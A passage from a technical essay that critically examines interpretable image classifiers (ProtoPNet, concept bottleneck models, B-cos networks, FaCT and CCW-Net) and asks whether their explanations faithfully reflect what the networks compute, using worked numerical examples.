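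She also objects that many explanations leave out too much to make sense. In her example, heatmaps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" on the same photograph look almost identical. This is a fair criticism of heatmaps, but it applies less to methods such as CRAFT, which also suggest what the evidence was.

The remaining premises concern the people who use a model. Judges find it hard to combine a black box's output with facts it ignores, and many may not know that COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current crime. People also make more data-entry mistakes with complicated models. If a form has 130 entries, each with a 1% chance of a typing error, about 73% of forms will contain at least one error, assuming the errors are independent. These are good reasons to prefer short formulas for tables of data, but the argument about typing errors doesn't apply to photographs, because their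 pixels aren't entered by hand.

The five premises, if true, count only against black boxes and after-the-fact explanations. Rudin also claims that interpretable models supply explanations that are "faithful to what the model actually computes", but each design needs its own evidence for that, as Jacovi and Goldberg pointed out. The evidence is plain for a model made of three rules about age and past crimes, because its inputs already have names. An image classifier has to compute its named inputs from pixels, usually with an ordinary CNN.

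### Comparing patches with stored examples

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, introduced ProtoPNet, a network that classifies an image by comparing its parts with parts of training images. Rudin is one of the researchers. They trained it to recognise 200 species of bird. It classifies a photograph in four steps:

1. Ordinary convolutional layers turn the photograph into a 7 × 7 grid, with a list of 128, 256 or 512 numbers in each cell.
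2. The network stores ten prototypes per species, each a list of the same length. It measures the squared distance d² between each prototype and each cell, and converts it into a similarity, log((d² + 1)/(d² + ε)), where ε is a small constant.
3. For each prototype, it keeps only the highest similarity found anywhere in the photograph.
4. It multiplies these similarities by weights and adds up the products to get a logit for each species.

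In one example, a photograph of a clay-coloured sparrow had a similarity of 3.954 to the prototype for the head of that species and 1.447 to the prototype for the head of a Brewer's sparrow. At the start of training, a prototype has a weight of 1 for its own species and −0.5 for every other. With those weights, the two prototypes would add 3.954 − 0.72 = 3.23 points to "clay-coloured sparrow" and 1.447 − 1.98 = −0.53 points to "Brewer's sparrow".

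Training first adjusts the convolutional layers and the prototypes. It penalises wrong answers, images with no cell close to a prototype of their own species, and images with any cell close to a prototype of another species. The program then replaces each prototype with the nearest cell from a training image of the same species, so each prototype corresponds to a real patch that users can look at. Finally, it adjusts the weights in the last layer.

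*This looks like what?* (2025) gives three reasons why researchers consider ProtoPNet inherently interpretable: the last layer is a simple linear model, the decision rests only on the prototypes, and the prototypes reflect meaningful parts of the data. The first two describe how the network computes its decision and are true by construction. Training doesn't guarantee the third, because it uses only species labels, which don't indicate whether two patches that are close inside the network look alike to a person.

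For example, suppose each cell holds two numbers, and a stored head is (0.8, 0.2). In a new photograph, the bird's head is (0.5, 0.6) and a branch is (0.8, 0.3). Their squared distances from the stored head are 0.25 and 0.01, so if ε is negligible, the similarities are 1.6 for the head and 4.6 for the branch. ProtoPNet would keep the larger similarity, 4.6, and multiply it by the correct weight. The sum would be exact, but the "this looks like that" explanation would match a branch to a head.

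*FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) counts ProtoPNet among the designs that often give unfaithful explanations. It cites *This Looks Like That... Does It?* (Hoffmann and colleagues, 2021), which showed that similarity inside the network need not match what people see as similar. This agrees with ProtoPNet's many mismatched patches in the FunnyBirds tests.

The highlighted patch can also be smaller than the region the network used. The program makes the heatmap by enlarging a 7 × 7 grid, in which each cell corresponds to a square of 32 × 32 pixels. But in VGG-16, one of the networks Chen and colleagues used, a cell's values can depend on a region up to 212 pixels wide in a photograph 224 pixels wide. When the highlighted patch shows only a head, the similarity may therefore come from the wings or the background.

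Chen and colleagues examined the network's reasoning process but did not measure whether each prototype responds to one nameable pattern, because they considered Broden, the image collection behind Network Dissection, unsuitable for bird species. Even a correct match between two birds' heads does not show whether they are similar in colour, shape or texture. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) offers a method for explaining ProtoPNet's prototypes after training, although ProtoPNet was designed to make such explanations unnecessary.

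### Concepts named in advance

In a concept bottleneck model, people name the concepts before training. The network first predicts these concepts, such as "has yellow belly" and "has pointed beak", then derives its answer from those predictions alone. Koh and colleagues introduced the design in 2020. Rountree, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models*, use a version that classifies 200 bird species from 112 concepts. When the last layer is linear, each concept's score times its weight for a species is its exact contribution to that species' logit.

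The weakness is leakage, in which a concept's score carries information beyond the concept. Suppose two species both have yellow bellies, and the network gives "has yellow belly" a score of 0.9 for species A and 0.8 for species B. Both scores correctly count as "present". If the next layer multiplies the score by 100 and subtracts 85, the result is 5 for species A and −5 for species B. The network has then used the belly score to distinguish two species with the same belly colour. The explanation "because of the yellow belly" is therefore false, even though the network identified the concept correctly in both species and the arithmetic is exact.

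Rounding every score to 0 or 1 would remove that kind of leakage, but not the possibility that the network infers a concept from the wrong part of the image. The bird labels make this likely, because people assigned them to whole species rather than to individual photographs. A photograph in which the belly is hidden still has the label "yellow belly" if the species has one. A network could therefore recognise the species from its head and then fill in the belly. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues also list concept bottlenecks among the designs with often unfaithful explanations, citing a 2021 paper by Margeloiu and colleagues, *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*

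### Making every layer add up

ProtoPNet and concept bottlenecks leave the layers below their readable last step unexplained. B-cos networks, which Böhle, Fritz and Schiele introduced in 2022, extend the exact sum to the whole network. A B-cos unit has no added constant and no ReLU, and computes

output = (w · x) |cos θ|^(B−1),

where w is the list of weights scaled to length 1, x is the input, θ is the angle between them and B is a number above 1. The output is large only when the input points in nearly the same direction as the weights, so training pushes the weights to resemble the patterns they detect.

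For any one image, the factor |cos θ|^(B−1) is a number, so the unit multiplies its inputs by fixed weights. A stack of such layers does the same, so every logit is a weighted sum of the pixels, with weights that depend on the image and no constant term. A ReLU network without bias terms also has this property, but the weights in a B-cos network's sum tend to look like the object, which makes the heatmaps easier to read.

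Contributions that add up exactly to the output do not show what would happen if an input were missing. For example, a B-cos unit with weights (1, 0), B = 2 and inputs 3 and 4 has an input vector of length 5, so cos θ is 3/5 and the output is 3 × 0.6 = 1.8. The first input contributes 1.8 and the second contributes 0. But setting the second input to zero raises the output from 1.8 to 3, because the input vector then points in the same direction as the weights. Gradient times input gives 2.95 and −1.15 for the same unit, which also add up to 1.8, so an exact sum alone doesn't determine how to divide the output among the inputs.

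### FaCT

A B-cos heatmap doesn't show which concepts a network used. FaCT adds this information by inserting a sparse autoencoder into a trained B-cos network. The autoencoder rebuilds a layer's activations from a list of 8,192 or 16,384 concepts, of which only a few, usually 16 or 32, can be active at each position. The later layers receive only the rebuilt activations.

This removes the remainder that an ordinary autoencoder explanation leaves unexplained. In the earlier example, where one feature explained 8.25 of the 10 points, FaCT would pass on only the rebuilt activations and drop the remainder, so the score would be 8.25 and the feature would account for all of it. The explanation is exact for this new network, which differs slightly from the original.

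The autoencoder has no constants either, so a logit is exactly the sum of the concepts' contributions, and each concept's activation is exactly a sum over pixels. For one photograph of a school bus, the concept "yellow" supplied 4.3% of the logit. The same calculation works between layers, where an early concept for curves supplied 2.9% of the activation of a later concept for wheels.

Parchami-Araghi and colleagues tested two CNNs and a transformer on ImageNet. Inserting the autoencoder lowered accuracy by less than 3% compared with the original B-cos network. On the 200 bird species, a FaCT version of ResNet-34 lost less than 1%. These results support Rudin's claim that making a network interpretable need not reduce its accuracy much, although the comparison is with B-cos networks rather than ordinary ones.

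The researchers created the C²-score to check whether each concept responds to similar things in different images. They use features from DINOv2, a separate vision model, to describe the region that activates a concept, and calculate how similar these descriptions are across images. They then subtract the similarity of randomly chosen regions, so a score of 0 means the concept is no more consistent than chance. The table compares FaCT's concepts with the single channels (filters) of the original B-cos networks.

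| Network and layer | Single channels | FaCT concepts |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, last block, ImageNet | 0.09 | 0.37 |
| DenseNet-121, third of four blocks, ImageNet | 0.11 | 0.39 |
| ResNet-34, third of four blocks, birds | 0.24 | 0.37 |
| ResNet-34, last block, birds | 0.32 | 0.58 |

The improvement is large, but the score assumes that images another network treats as similar also look similar to people, and that assumption failed for ProtoPNet. The researchers checked the C²-score against human ratings in a user study with 38 participants. Its ranking of late-layer concepts correlated positively with every participant's ranking, and the correlation was above 0.7 for 20 of them. However, the score used only the top 5% of activating images for most concepts, and the participants saw only the top ten. As with filters, this may make the concepts look more consistent than they are.

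The participants rated each concept's interpretability from 1 to 5. They found FaCT's concepts far more interpretable than single channels, in both early and late layers. Highlighting the pixels that activated a concept raised the ratings of early-layer concepts by about 0.5 points on average. The detailed results cover concepts that had scored 2.5 or less without highlighting, and concepts selected for low scores tend to score higher when rated again, even without highlighting. The ratings measure whether people can see a common pattern, so they are evidence of plausibility.

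FaCT's arithmetic doesn't depend on the concepts' names. When the network mistook a photograph of basketball for volleyball, the researchers found four concepts that had contributed to both logits, which they described as a ball, jerseys, a person in a sports shirt, and limbs. An automatic labelling method called the last two "rugby" and "flexible", even though the researchers had picked the best of its top three suggestions. Calling the limbs concept "flexible" doesn't change its exact contribution to the volleyball logit, but it could mislead a reader. Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues (2025) note in *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* that a faithful explanation misleads people who misinterpret it as much as a biased one does.

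Some of FaCT's concepts may have no useful name. A few in the earlier layers were active on every image, and removing them made accuracy collapse. The researchers suspect that these concepts represent the average activations, which the autoencoder needs to rebuild any image. Such a concept can add a lot to a logit without helping to explain why one image differs from another. The list of concepts also changes somewhat when researchers train the autoencoder with a different limit on active concepts, although the contributions in each list add up exactly to the logit.

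A concept's exact contribution may not match the effect of removing it, so the researchers also removed concepts in order of contribution, using 400 ImageNet photographs. Logits and accuracy fell faster than when they ordered the concepts by gradient or by Sobol index, the measure CRAFT uses, even when they left the always-active concepts in place. The comparison with Sobol indices is a little unfair, because the large number of concepts limited them to 4 rounds of sampling per image, where CRAFT uses 32. Even so, the result is good evidence that FaCT's contributions identify concepts the network depends on.

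### How much of the output the right concepts carry

Rountree and colleagues want to know whether a network's output depends on the concepts present in the image. They built the Causal Concept Wrapper Network (CCW-Net), which converts features from a trained network into one vector per concept. Each vector's length, between 0 and 1, represents how strongly its concept is present. An attention layer then combines the vectors into an output, and a vector of length zero contributes nothing.

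The table compares it with a concept bottleneck on the 112 bird concepts. The number of wrong concepts follows from the accuracy.

| | CCW-Net | Concept bottleneck |
|---|---|---|
| Concept accuracy | 99.6% | 97.7% |
| Wrong concepts per image | about 0.4 | about 2.6 |
| Share of the effect from concepts labelled present | 91.3% | 41.6% |
| Share of the effect from concepts labelled absent | 8.7% | 58.4% |
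| Weight on concept errors in training | 1.0 | 0.01 |

To calculate the shares, the researchers set each concept to "absent" in turn and divided the resulting change in the output by the total of all the changes. They added up the shares of the concepts labelled present, which number about 7 of the 112 in an average image. In both networks, the whole output passes through the concepts, so the shares don't measure how much bypasses them.

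This measure depends heavily on how close to zero the absent concepts score. Suppose every concept has a weight of 1, each of the 7 present concepts scores 0.95, and each of the 105 absent ones scores 0.09. Setting the present concepts to zero one at a time changes the output by 6.65 in total, and doing the same for the absent ones changes it by 9.45. The present concepts' share is then 41%. If the absent ones each scored 0.006 instead, their total would be 0.63 and the present concepts' share would be 91%. Both networks would have perfect concept accuracy and use the concepts in the same way.

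The bird comparison changed the training penalty as well as the architecture, although Rountree and colleagues describe it as isolating the effect of the architecture. Training penalised concept errors, relative to species errors, 100 times as heavily in CCW-Net as in the bottleneck. This pushes the scores of absent concepts towards zero and may account for some of the gap between 91.3% and 41.6%. The concept accuracies are also less comparable than they look, because a network that called every concept absent would be about 94% accurate, and the bottleneck made nearly six times as many errors as CCW-Net. The network that supplied CCW-Net's features had already been trained on about 80% of the test images, and the comparison doesn't include species accuracy.

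The measure also treats an absent concept as having no effect, even if the network relies on its absence. The lack of a crest, for example, can be a good reason to reject a species that has one. But the measure works by setting a concept's score to zero, which changes nothing if the score is already zero.

CCW-Net's arithmetic is less exact than FaCT's because setting one concept to zero also changes how much attention the others receive, so the concepts' separate effects need not add up to the total. Rountree and colleagues designed extra training losses to make the effects add up and to stop absent concepts from influencing the output, but they didn't use these losses on the bird data.

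The researchers did use the extra losses for a network that controls an aircraft in a simulator, with four concepts such as "climb" and "dive". They measured the shares differently here, by swapping concept vectors between similar situations. The active concepts' share was 94.5% with the extra losses, 88.1% without them, and 50.0% for an earlier design. The researchers also added a placebo concept. It accounted for 28.2% of the effect with the extra losses and 98.2% without them, while the accuracy of the real concepts hardly changed. The architecture alone therefore doesn't prevent an irrelevant concept from determining nearly the whole output. The researchers didn't run the placebo test on the bird network, which was trained without the extra losses.

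Rountree and colleagues limit their causal claims to the path from the concepts to the output. Even a share of 100% would not show that the vector called "has yellow belly" responds to bellies. To test this, a researcher could recolour only the belly in a photograph and see whether that vector changes while the vectors for the head and wings stay the same.
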